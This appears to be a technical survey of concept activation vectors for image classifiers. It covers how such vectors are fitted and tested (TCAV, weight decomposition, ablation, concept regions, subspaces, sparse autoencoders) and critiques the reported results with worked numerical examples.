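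Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the images the network learned from. They estimated the resemblance by retraining the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each probe dataset. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is closer to the scene photographs used in training, though neither is very close. A similar dataset makes a vector more relevant to the images the network will see, but it does not separate horses from grass if the two also appear together in that dataset.

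### Choosing better negatives

If a researcher chooses negatives in which grass is as common as in the horse photographs, $q_1$ equals $q_0$ and the grass term disappears from the equation for the pattern vector. An empty meadow is a hard negative, meaning an image that lacks the concept but that a probe is likely to accept. Including meadows also makes grass a poor predictor, so a classifier trained on these images has to rely on other features.

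Matching negatives this way requires knowing which accompanying features matter. The photographs that the first probe wrongly accepted in the false-positive experiment can help find them, and can then be added to the negatives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest such hard negatives as future work. A person still has to judge which ones to add. Adding roads to the negatives for "car" removes something that only accompanies cars, but filling the negatives for "dog" with cats would remove fur and four legs from the vector and leave only what distinguishes dogs from cats.

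They did try subtracting the second probe's vector from the first. With both at length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v_{\text{corrected}} = v_1 - (v_1 \cdot v_2)\, v_2,$$

which is at right angles to $v_2$. At the average cosine of 0.62, this removes 38% of the first vector's squared length. Synthesised images for "car" then showed much less road and vegetation, and most other concepts also looked clearer. This evidence rests on visual judgment, and subtraction has the same weakness as hard negatives, since it removes whatever the concept shares with the mistaken photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that training with hard negatives might work better.

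Swapping backgrounds during training is another option. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) separate each object from its background with a second network, fill in the hole, and combine the objects with other filled-in backgrounds. They report that image classifiers trained this way rely less on backgrounds, even when no original training image breaks the correlation. The method would suit concepts that always appear with the same kind of background, although they tested classifiers, not concept vectors. A vector fitted to such images would need testing on other images, such as real photographs of horses on beaches, because good accuracy on swapped backgrounds might only show that the vector works on edited pictures.

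## Whether the network uses the direction

A network can ignore a unit from which a concept is perfectly decodable, as in the earlier watermark example. It can also ignore a direction that combines several units, even if it uses each of those units. Pahde and colleagues construct an example with two units and two classes. The network computes $a_1 - a_2$ and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B if it is negative. Some images of class A contain a concept that raises both activations by the same amount. An image with activations (3, 1) scores 2, and if the concept raises them to (5, 3), the score is still 2. The concept's direction, (1, 1), is at right angles to the class weights, (1, −1), so moving along it never changes the score.

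Real networks can have many directions that don't affect their output. The last layer of ResNet-50 turns 2,048 averaged activations into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on any score. A random vector has about half of its squared length in those dimensions.

### Measuring sensitivity along a vector

Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures how a class score responds to a tiny step along a concept vector. Kim and colleagues treat the score of class k as a function $h_k$ of one layer's activations. For a concept vector v of length 1, the sensitivity on image x is

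$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, on which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If "striped" has a score of 1 for "zebra", a small step towards stripes would raise the network's zebra output on every zebra photograph. In the two-unit example, the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so its dot product with (1, 1) is 0, which correctly indicates that the network ignores the concept.

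The TCAV score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, regardless of how large the sensitivity is. A vector with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every image scores 1, while one with a sensitivity of 10 on 60% of the images and −0.1 on the rest scores 0.6. The score is even less informative near the end of a network, when only averaging and a linear classifier follow the layer. The gradient is then the same for every image, so even a random vector will almost always score exactly 0 or 1.

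### The significance test

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit each vector many times, typically 500, with different random negatives. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 because a vector fitted to two random sets is equally likely to point either way, and reversing it turns a score of s into 1 − s. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

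With 500 runs, a negligible effect can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The runs also use the same concept images, so passing the test doesn't show that other photographs of stripes would give the same result. A stricter test would compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random sets of images and to unrelated textures.

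Using more negatives per run makes the vector more stable, but it doesn't necessarily stabilize the score. In experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off, and for one layer of ResNet-50 the fitted curve approaches a standard deviation of about 0.04. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a slight change in the vector flips the sensitivity's sign. But if the vector converges, each sign should eventually stop changing unless the sensitivity is exactly zero, so the plateau might disappear with far more than the 300 negatives they tried.

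### Tests where the answer is known

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly which features mattered to the classification. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the captions were correct. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied, and the TCAV score for the picture rose along with accuracy. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect whether a network uses a concept, though captions are much easier to separate from a photograph than a background such as pasture is from a horse.

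They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The network often mistook mild cases for that grade, so the result may have revealed a real fault. However, the experiment did not test whether the aneurysms caused the errors.

The measured sensitivity can depend on the type of concept vector. In the two-unit example, Pahde and colleagues added a distractor and rotated it. The sensitivity along the pattern vector stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the SVM's vector changed with the distractor's angle. A classifier vector can therefore suggest that a network uses a concept that it does not use.

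The opposite error, missing a concept the network uses, can occur with the synthetic birds, because an accurate network must use the part that defines each class. Pahde and colleagues measured the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, so the best possible result is a distance of 0.5. Pattern vectors reached this distance in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier vectors fell short in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

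This measure doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. A TCAV score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though it would mean that a step towards a bird's defining wing lowers the score for the bird's own class. Noise in the classifier vectors produced negative sensitivities for some wing images in VGG16. In ResNet18, every type of vector achieved the best possible result, possibly because little besides averaging and a linear classifier follows the last convolutional layer.

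### A dog vector and 1,000 classes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured the effect of a dog vector on all 1,000 classes of ResNet-50, 117 of which are dog breeds. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they used the same dog photographs for every class. A score of 70% for "beagle" therefore means a step along the dog vector would raise the network's output for "beagle" on 70% of the dog photographs, whatever breeds they show.

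Dog breeds scored about 70%, while most other classes scored close to 50%. Classifier, pattern and mask-fitted vectors gave similar results, with scores that differed mainly by a small constant. Pooling the activations before fitting removed most of this difference. It also brought the scores closer to 50% overall and reduced the peaks for related classes, such as primates.

The other classes are a useful control because all the scores come from the same vector and photographs. But a vector for fur might also favour dog breeds. Repeating the test with a cat vector would show how specific the effect is.

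It is also unclear whether unrelated classes should score 50%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define sensitivity using predicted probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose the network already recognises a dog, and a step along the vector raises the network's scores for all dog breeds equally without affecting its scores for other classes. The probability of every other class would then fall, giving those classes TCAV scores near 0. A clean dog direction should therefore separate breeds from other classes much more sharply than 70% against 50%.

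Several late layers showed no clear peak for dog breeds, although concepts generally become easier to decode towards the end of a network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think the vectors in these layers probably don't match the concept. The network may instead have already separated the breeds by then and make little use of a general dog direction. Either explanation could produce a low TCAV score, so the score alone can't show which is correct.

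### Splitting a class's weights into concepts

In the last layer, where class scores are weighted sums of activations, one can look for concepts in the weights themselves. In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) write the weight vector of class k as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder:

$$w_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj} c_j + r_k.$$

Taking the dot product with an image's averaged activations $\bar a$ splits the class score in the same way:

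$$w_k \cdot \bar a + b_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj} (c_j \cdot \bar a) + r_k \cdot \bar a + b_k.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{kj}$ is how many points concept j adds to the class score for each point an image scores on the concept's vector. If "bed" has a coefficient of 2 for the class "bedroom", and a photograph scores 3 on the bed vector, the bed adds 6 points to the bedroom score. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), the method allows no negative coefficients, because they are harder to interpret, and limits how many can be nonzero. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) adds that a greedy algorithm selects the concepts, making the best available choice at each step.

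The coefficients depend on which concepts are in the sum. Suppose the weights for "bedroom" are (2, 1), the bed vector is (1, 0) and the pillow vector is (0.8, 0.6). The table gives the coefficients that leave the shortest remainder.

| Concepts in the sum | Coefficient of "bed" | Coefficient of "pillow" | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 2 | None | 1 |
| Pillow | None | 2.2 | 0.4 |
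| Bed and pillow | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

Adding "pillow" reduces the coefficient of "bed" from 2 to 0.67, although the network and the bed vector do not change. A small coefficient therefore does not show that the network makes little use of a concept. The method also excludes negative coefficients, so it can miss concepts that lower the score for a class. For example, a bathtub might lower the score for "bedroom", but this effect would be included in the remainder.

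The size of the remainder matters as much as the coefficients. If the coefficients minimise the remainder's length, the concepts account for a share $1 - \lVert r_k \rVert^2 / \lVert w_k \rVert^2$ of the weight vector's squared length. But in a layer with 512 units, the ten best of 660 random vectors would typically account for about 12% of it. With 512 independent vectors and no limits on the coefficients, the remainder would be zero even if the vectors were meaningless. A short remainder can still contribute a lot to the score of an image whose activations lie along it.

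*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) treats everything orthogonal to the discovered concepts as one extra component, so the contributions of all the components add up to the class score, apart from the bias. This does not make the extra component interpretable.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues evaluated their explanations with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and report that the explanations were more faithful and interpretable than those of other methods. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Someone who expects beds in bedrooms will probably accept "bed" as an explanation, even if the network relies on the wallpaper.

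### Removing a direction from the activations

Another test is to change the activations and run the rest of the network on the result. The simplest way to remove a direction v of length 1 is a projection,

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\, v,$$

which makes the dot product with v zero. However, this can produce activations that the network never normally encounters. In the earlier example with a distractor, an image with the concept had activations (2, 1), and the same image without it had (1, 1).

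| Change | Result | What the result corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the pattern vector (1, 0) once | (1, 1) | The same image without the concept |
| Project out the pattern vector | (0, 1) | No possible image |
| Project out the separating vector (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | An image without the concept but with a stronger distractor |

Projecting out the pattern vector removes the first unit's whole activation, including the part that came from the distractor. This can leave activations such as (0, 1), which don't occur in normal images because the first unit is never below the second. The output could then change just because the activations are unusual. Adding a direction can also produce activations that don't normally occur. For example, adding (2, −2) to (1, 1) gives (3, −1), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

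Removing random directions, with changes of the same size, would help show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the activations. TCAV uses an infinitely small step, which largely avoids this problem but can miss a concept that affects the output only above some threshold.

Removing a vector also removes any other concepts mixed into it, such as the grass in a pattern vector for "horse", so a drop in the horse score could come from losing the grass. Subtracting only a grass vector from the activations for the same photographs would help separate the two effects. If the score doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may also encode horses along a second direction that remains intact.

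### Training a network to stop using an artefact

Pahde and colleagues tested whether concept vectors can stop a network from relying on an artefact, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. Their method, RR-ClArC, does not delete the direction from the activations. Instead, they continue training the network with an extra penalty,

$$\big(\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2,$$

where f is the network's output and h is the artefact vector. This penalises the output for being sensitive to the artefact, but the activations can still encode it.

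To measure reliance on the artefact, they inserted it into every test image. Without correction, timestamps reduced ResNet18's accuracy on skin lesions from 0.84 to 0.54. This drop is direct evidence that the network uses the timestamps, and measuring it requires no concept vector. For images with the artefact, the table compares accuracy after correction with different vectors. Lasso is a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero.

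| Network and artefact | No correction | Lasso | Ridge | Logistic | SVM | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, X-ray brightness | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0, X-ray brightness | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
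| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The pattern vector worked best in three of the four tests with artificial artefacts. The exception was X-ray brightness in ResNet18, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with the artefact's direction. Band-aids occur naturally in the skin-lesion collection, but neither network relied on them much, so there was little to correct.

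Results for VGG16 also favour the pattern vector. Pahde and colleagues estimated how much each part of the image contributed to the output. The timestamp's share dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern vector, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with classifier vectors.

These gains sometimes came with lower accuracy on images without the artefact. Correcting for timestamps with the pattern vector lowered ResNet18's accuracy on these images from 0.84 to 0.76. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting for brightness lowered it from 0.79 to 0.74. The penalty may have suppressed useful features along with the artefact. Differences in the strength of the correction could also explain part of the pattern vector's advantage. Comparing the vectors at equal accuracy on artefact-free images would test this.

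The correction was also incomplete. In EfficientNet-B0, the TCAV score for the measured timestamp direction was 0.39 away from 0.5 before the correction and 0.38 away after it. The score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity, so the sensitivity may have become much weaker without affecting the score.

### Deleting single units

Deleting a unit by setting its activation map to zero is the same as projecting out the vector that has a 1 for that unit and 0 for every other unit. Deleting units tests Freiesleben's second requirement for representing a concept, that removing part of the network must change what the network can do with the concept.

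In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is deleted. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed this, but found that selectivity does help predict the damage to particular classes. Overall accuracy can hide such damage because it averages over all classes. If a unit matters for only 5 of 1,000 equally common classes, deleting it can lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even if the network then misclassifies every image from those five classes.

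Bau, Zhu and colleagues deleted small groups of units from a scene classifier in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Deleting the few units that mattered most for one kind of scene greatly reduced accuracy on that scene but barely changed average accuracy across all scenes. This is stronger evidence that the network uses those units than a match between their activations and a labeled concept.

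Deleting units one at a time can make a widely distributed concept look unimportant. If a network spreads a concept evenly over 40 units, deleting one removes only 2.5% of the signal. Deleting all 40 would remove the concept along with everything else those units respond to. In AlexNet, for example, deleting unit 66 would probably affect the network's responses to sheep, horses and cows.

Projecting out a concept vector changes activations only along that direction. If the vector is accurate, this should damage the concept more than deleting its best unit does, and harm other concepts less than deleting all 40 units. Testing this would require comparing all three interventions on the same concept and measuring accuracy on classes that should depend on the concept and classes that should not.

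## Concepts that one vector does not cover

A concept vector has one weight per unit, so it can identify a concept only if a single hyperplane separates the concept's activations from all others. This separation can fail when a concept has several forms. For example, a layer might respond to the face and clothes of a nearby person but only to the outline of a distant one, and a vector that averages the two may fit neither. Separation can also fail if two concepts produce nearly the same activations, as cars and small trucks may, or if a concept's activations lie on both sides of all the others. Fong and Vedaldi's method would give a poor IoU in each case, and a reader could not tell the cause from the score alone.

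### One vector for each image

Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate vector to each image, called a local concept embedding, and study how these vectors differ. For an image with mask L, they take the weighted sum of the raw activation maps, enlarge it to 100 by 100 pixels and apply a sigmoid to get a predicted mask M. They then adjust the weights to increase the agreement between the two masks,

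$$\frac{1}{hw} \sum_p \Big[ \alpha M_p L_p + (1 - \alpha)(1 - M_p)(1 - L_p) \Big].$$

Here hw is the number of pixels and 1 − α is the share of this one image that the concept covers. The formula follows Net2Vec's printed loss, which has no logarithms. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the problem non-convex, so a fit can get stuck at a bad solution. When all weights started at zero, about 1% of the fits in DETR failed completely, compared with 10% in the last layer of ViT.

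Ward's method groups the vectors into clusters. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and at every step the method merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster means. The merges form a tree that can be cut at any height. When the tree contains several concepts, an algorithm moves down from the root and stops at a branch if more than 80% of the branch's vectors belong to one concept, or if the branch holds fewer than 5% of all vectors. For plots, the vectors are compressed to two dimensions and fitted with a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

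Cutting the tree for "car" by hand gave three groups in the object detectors DETR and YOLOv5, for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and middle groups. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet's photographs, which usually centre on one object, contain few distant cars, and because the grids in the classifiers' late layers are too coarse for small cars. Vectors for "person" formed groups by distance and by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

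Averaging all the local vectors for a concept gave a worse detector than Net2Vec's full vector, while averages within clusters matched the full vector or did slightly better. This fits the idea that a single average mixes together several forms of a concept. However, the comparison uses the best-matching cluster average for each image. If the annotated mask determines the match, having several vectors to choose from would raise the score even if the concept had no real sub-concepts.

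### Confused concepts and different backgrounds

To measure confusion, Mikriukov and colleagues cluster the vectors for all concepts together and compute purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For 19 concepts from MS COCO, purity in the last layer ranged from 0.22 in DETR to 0.61 in SWIN. An earlier layer of DETR reached 0.48. Random clusters would score somewhat above 1/19, or 0.05, so the vectors carry information about the concept, but most clusters are far from pure. The 5% rule may exaggerate the confusion, because the algorithm accepts a small mixed branch even if one more split would separate its concepts.

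Cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network. Some of this comes from the annotations, where the same region is "car" in one mask and "truck" in another. No vector can separate the two labels in that case, because they have the same activations. "Truck" also covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, which look quite different.

Other confusions suggest that the local vectors depend on the background. The vectors for "boat" and "elephant" were close in three networks, apparently because photographs of both often show water. Mikriukov and colleagues intend their vectors to capture context, since each separates an object from the background of its own photograph. But this means clusters of vectors need not correspond to clusters in how the network represents the object.

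For example, suppose a layer has three units, and a cat always produces the activations (1, 0, 0), a sofa (0, 1, 0) and grass (0, 0, 1). In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, a fit that starts from zero changes only the first two weights and gives a vector in the direction (1, −1, 0). For a cat on grass, it gives (1, 0, −1). These vectors are 60 degrees apart and would form two clusters, although the network represents both cats identically. The single vector (1, −1, −1) would work for both photographs.

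The groups of surfers and skiers could therefore reflect sea and snow. Distance is a more plausible sub-concept, though distant cars may also have different surroundings. One could test this by pasting the same car onto several backgrounds, fitting a vector for each and checking whether the groups remain. Mikriukov and colleagues propose a similar method for future work, fitting one vector to an object on many random backgrounds.

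Local vectors are also fitted to little data. A standard ViT of the size used in the study has 196 patches per image and 768 numbers per patch, so many different vectors could fit the same mask. The fits are not arbitrary, though. When noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value was added to the images, vectors in ViT's last layer still had an average correlation of 0.84 with those for the clean images. In SWIN's last layer, the average was only 0.47.

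### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the vector with a region of activation space that can have several separate parts. Its example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last layer must make the four classes linearly separable, but it doesn't have to make striped animals linearly separable from unstriped ones.

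Suppose the classes have these activations, measured from the layer's mean.

| Class | Activations | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

A linear classifier can identify all four classes by using each class's own activations as its weights, but no single vector can detect stripes. For any weights, the scores of the tiger and the zebra add up to zero, and so do those of the lion and the cow, so no threshold can separate one pair from the other. The difference between the two pairs' mean activations is also zero.

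Crabbé and van der Schaar instead measure how close an activation vector a is to the examples with and without the concept, using a kernel κ, a function that is larger for closer points. With n examples of each kind, the concept density is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^+) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^-).$$

With one example per class and $\kappa(a, a') = e^{-\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 / 2}$, the density is 0.37 at the tiger and zebra and −0.37 at the lion and cow, so its sign correctly classifies all four as striped or not. Computing the density requires comparing each new image with every example, so in practice a support vector classifier with the same kernel replaces it and uses only some of the examples. The concept's region is where this classifier predicts that the concept is present.

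If the kernel depends only on distances, rotating the activation space does not change which examples fall in the region. But the region depends on the scale of each unit, since multiplying one unit's activations by 10 would make that unit dominate the distances.

The added flexibility makes overfitting easier. A narrow enough kernel of this type can separate any set of distinct points, even if their labels are random, so separating the training images is no evidence that a layer encodes the concept. Testing on held-out images and on control concepts with random labels is even more important here than for vectors.

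A region also has no direction along which to measure sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with TCAR, the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the concept's region:

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_k = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ inside the region}}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

They report that these scores agree better with human annotations than TCAV scores do. However, the formula does not include the network's output. If every photograph of a class had a watermark that the network ignored, the class could have a TCAR score of 1. Agreement with annotations is a good test of whether a method detects a concept in a class's images, but TCAV is meant to measure whether the network uses the concept. Regions would require a separate test of this, such as moving an image's activations out of the region and checking the output.

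Regions also have no weights for individual units, so they do not show which units matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar can still draw a map for an image by measuring how much each pixel affects the concept density.

### Concepts with several dimensions

A subspace is more flexible than a single direction but more restricted than an arbitrary region. Suppose stripes at four angles produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), measured from the mean, and images without stripes stay near (0, 0). No hyperplane separates the striped images from the others, because the others lie in the middle. But the length of the activation vector within this plane is 1 for every striped image and about 0 for the others. Length in this two-dimensional subspace can therefore be used to detect stripes, and the vector's direction gives their angle. Length would not help with the tigers and lions, which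 are all equally far from the mean.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* introduces two methods that find subspaces without concept labels. They look for subspaces that matter to the network's output, rather than those that match an annotation. Let the columns of $U_k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span subspace k. Its contribution to the output is

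$$R_k = (U_k^T a) \cdot (U_k^T c),$$

where c describes how the output responds to each unit. For a simple attribution method, c is the gradient. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, their contributions add up to a · c.

In the earlier example of a concept that the network ignores, the output was $a_1 - a_2$, so c = (1, −1), and an image with the concept had activations (5, 3). By this formula, the concept's direction, (1, 1), contributes 0 to the output because it is perpendicular to c, while the direction (1, −1) contributes 2, which is the entire output. A search for large contributions would therefore miss this concept, however easy it is to decode.

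The simpler of the two methods, principal relevant component analysis, looks for one subspace of d dimensions with the largest average contribution. The average equals the trace of $U^T C U$, where

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[ a c^T + c a^T \big].$$

The best subspace is therefore the one spanned by the d eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. The other method divides the space into several subspaces. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, it found four, whose heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. A person has to name the subspaces by looking at the heatmaps. The subspaces also depend on what the method is explaining, so a different class could produce a different division of the same layer.

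### Finding a rotation without labels

To find their label-free rotation of the activation space, Doumanoglou and colleagues fit one detector for each unit in the layer. At each position with activation vector a, detector i computes

$$y_i = \sigma\left( \frac{w_i \cdot a - b_i}{M_i} \right),$$

where $b_i$ is a threshold and $M_i$ determines how gradually the detector switches on. The training objective has four parts.

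- **Sparsity.** Let $q_i$ be $y_i$ divided by the sum of all the y values. The entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$ is low when one detector accounts for most of the total.
- **Strong responses.** The term $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 y_i$ is low when the most active detectors have values close to 1.
- **No inactive detectors.** A penalty applies to any detector that responds at too few positions.
- **Wide margins.** The term 1/M favours thresholds that lie far from most activations.

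Sparsity alone is not enough. If three detectors have the values 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.28. Multiplying all three by 0.35 leaves the entropy unchanged, although no detector now exceeds 0.5. The second term penalises this solution by rising from 0.28 to 1.80.

The objective is based on the observation that a position shows only one of several mutually exclusive concepts, but its sparsity term also penalizes concepts that can occur together. For example, a position on a red car should activate both "car" and "red", yet the term favors activating only one, because one active detector has an entropy of 0 and two equally active detectors have an entropy of 1.

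They then name the directions with Network Dissection's procedure, choosing labels on Broden's training images and measuring IoU on held-out ones. From these IoUs they compute two scores. $S^1$ adds up the IoU of every direction, while $S^2$ adds up only the IoU of the best direction for each label. If two directions for "dog" have an IoU of 0.3 and 0.2 and one for "car" has 0.1, $S^1$ is 0.6 and $S^2$ is 0.4.

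The learned directions had a higher $S^1$ than the original units in both networks that Doumanoglou and colleagues studied in detail. $S^2$ also improved in ResNet18 but was about the same in VGG16. Without the penalty on inactive detectors, the learned directions had a much lower $S^1$ than the units.

Some of the learned directions' advantage over single units may come from the thresholds. The learned directions use their own thresholds, while each unit keeps only the top 0.5% of its activations, which severely limits its IoU on concepts that cover a large area of the image. Applying the 0.5% threshold to the learned directions would test whether the rotation itself helps.

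Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their directions with 660 supervised vectors from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, using only objects and parts. The 512 unlabelled directions had a higher $S^1$ despite being fewer, but the supervised vectors had a much higher $S^2$. They attribute this to supervised methods learning one direction per concept, while an unlabelled method can learn several directions for different forms of the same concept. This would be an advantage if one direction found dogs' heads and another found their bodies. But $S^1$ would also rise if two directions found much the same dogs. Measuring the IoU of their combined mask would distinguish the two cases.

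The directions must also be perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that this suits unrelated concepts and is only a slight restriction even for mutually exclusive ones, whose vectors might be expected to point away from each other. 512 vectors in a 512-dimensional space cannot all be more than about 90.1 degrees apart. The argument does not cover concepts that often occur together, such as a car and its door. A rotation also cannot have more directions than the layer has units.

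### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis drops this limit by allowing directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A layer with two units can represent three features if their directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, are 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −0.5.

| Active features | Dot product with $d_1$ | With $d_2$ | With $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
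| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, setting negative values to zero recovers it exactly. Two active features are still recognisable, but each appears half as strong, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this picture. It approximates an activation vector as $a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, where there are many more directions $d_i$ than units, the dot product of any two directions is at most a small number ε in absolute value, and only a few coefficients $z_i$ are nonzero. The directions in the toy example are too close together to meet the condition on dot products, but a layer with hundreds of units has room for thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

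Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for such directions. An encoder computes the coefficients from the activations, and a decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

which rewards an accurate reconstruction with small coefficients. Some versions instead keep only the k largest coefficients. The encoder plays the part of a separating vector, since it decides whether a feature is present, while the decoder's directions are more like pattern vectors, because they describe what each feature adds to the activations.

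With enough directions, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct many kinds of data from few active coefficients. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the network uses superposition, and the features the autoencoder finds still need independent tests.

### When an autoencoder splits a concept

Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a vision transformer, sparse autoencoders often split one visual concept among several features. For example, the map for "grass" may have holes in the middle of a lawn, where a different feature is active. One reason is that the training objective treats each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches, together with their coefficients, leaves the loss unchanged, so the objective does not favour features that cover a whole region.

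Patches in real images are not independent, however. A patch's neighbours explained more of the variation in its activations than the same number of random patches from the same image. To use this, Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. For the smooth coefficients $s_i$ of patch i, their method adds a penalty proportional to

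$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2.$$

Suppose a lawn covers four patches in a row. One feature could have the coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1, or two features could divide the lawn as 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1. The coefficients sum to 4 in both cases, so if both reconstruct the activations equally well, an ordinary autoencoder's training loss is the same for each. With all neighbour weights equal to 1, the new penalty is 0 for the single feature and 2 for the pair.

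Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better than a standard autoencoder in 288 of 300 settings with synthetic data. This test favoured the method because the data had the same combination of smooth and local parts that the method assumes. On DINOv2, the method improved the match between features and annotated concepts for all four types of autoencoder tested. It also made the maps more region-shaped, as expected, since the penalty directly favours such maps. Reconstruction was less accurate, mainly in fine spatial detail.

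The method cannot determine how large a concept should be. Someone looking for "dog" may want one feature for the whole animal, while someone looking for "ear" would want the same region divided into parts.

### Choosing, naming and reproducing directions

Supervised and unlabelled directions differ mainly in what people decide before the fit and what they have to work out afterwards.

| | Supervised vectors | Sparse autoencoder directions |
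|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | People choose it when they annotate images | It depends on the activations, the images and the number of directions |
| Names | Known before fitting | People assign them afterwards |
| What the method can miss | Features that nobody annotated | Named concepts that it divides or merges |
| Why results vary | Different examples, negatives or probe datasets | Different training runs and settings |

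Extracting concepts without labels still involves human choices, such as the size of the dictionary of directions. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of six networks, including ResNet50, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They note that a small dictionary gives broad concepts and a larger one gives finer ones. For photographs of clothes, they used 1,500 directions.

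Roberts and colleagues call these directions concept activation vectors, although the directions have no concept labels. To explain what a direction means, they show the image crops that activate it most. This has the same weakness as naming single units from their top images. Using annotated masks instead gives a measurable score but limits the names to the annotators' vocabulary.

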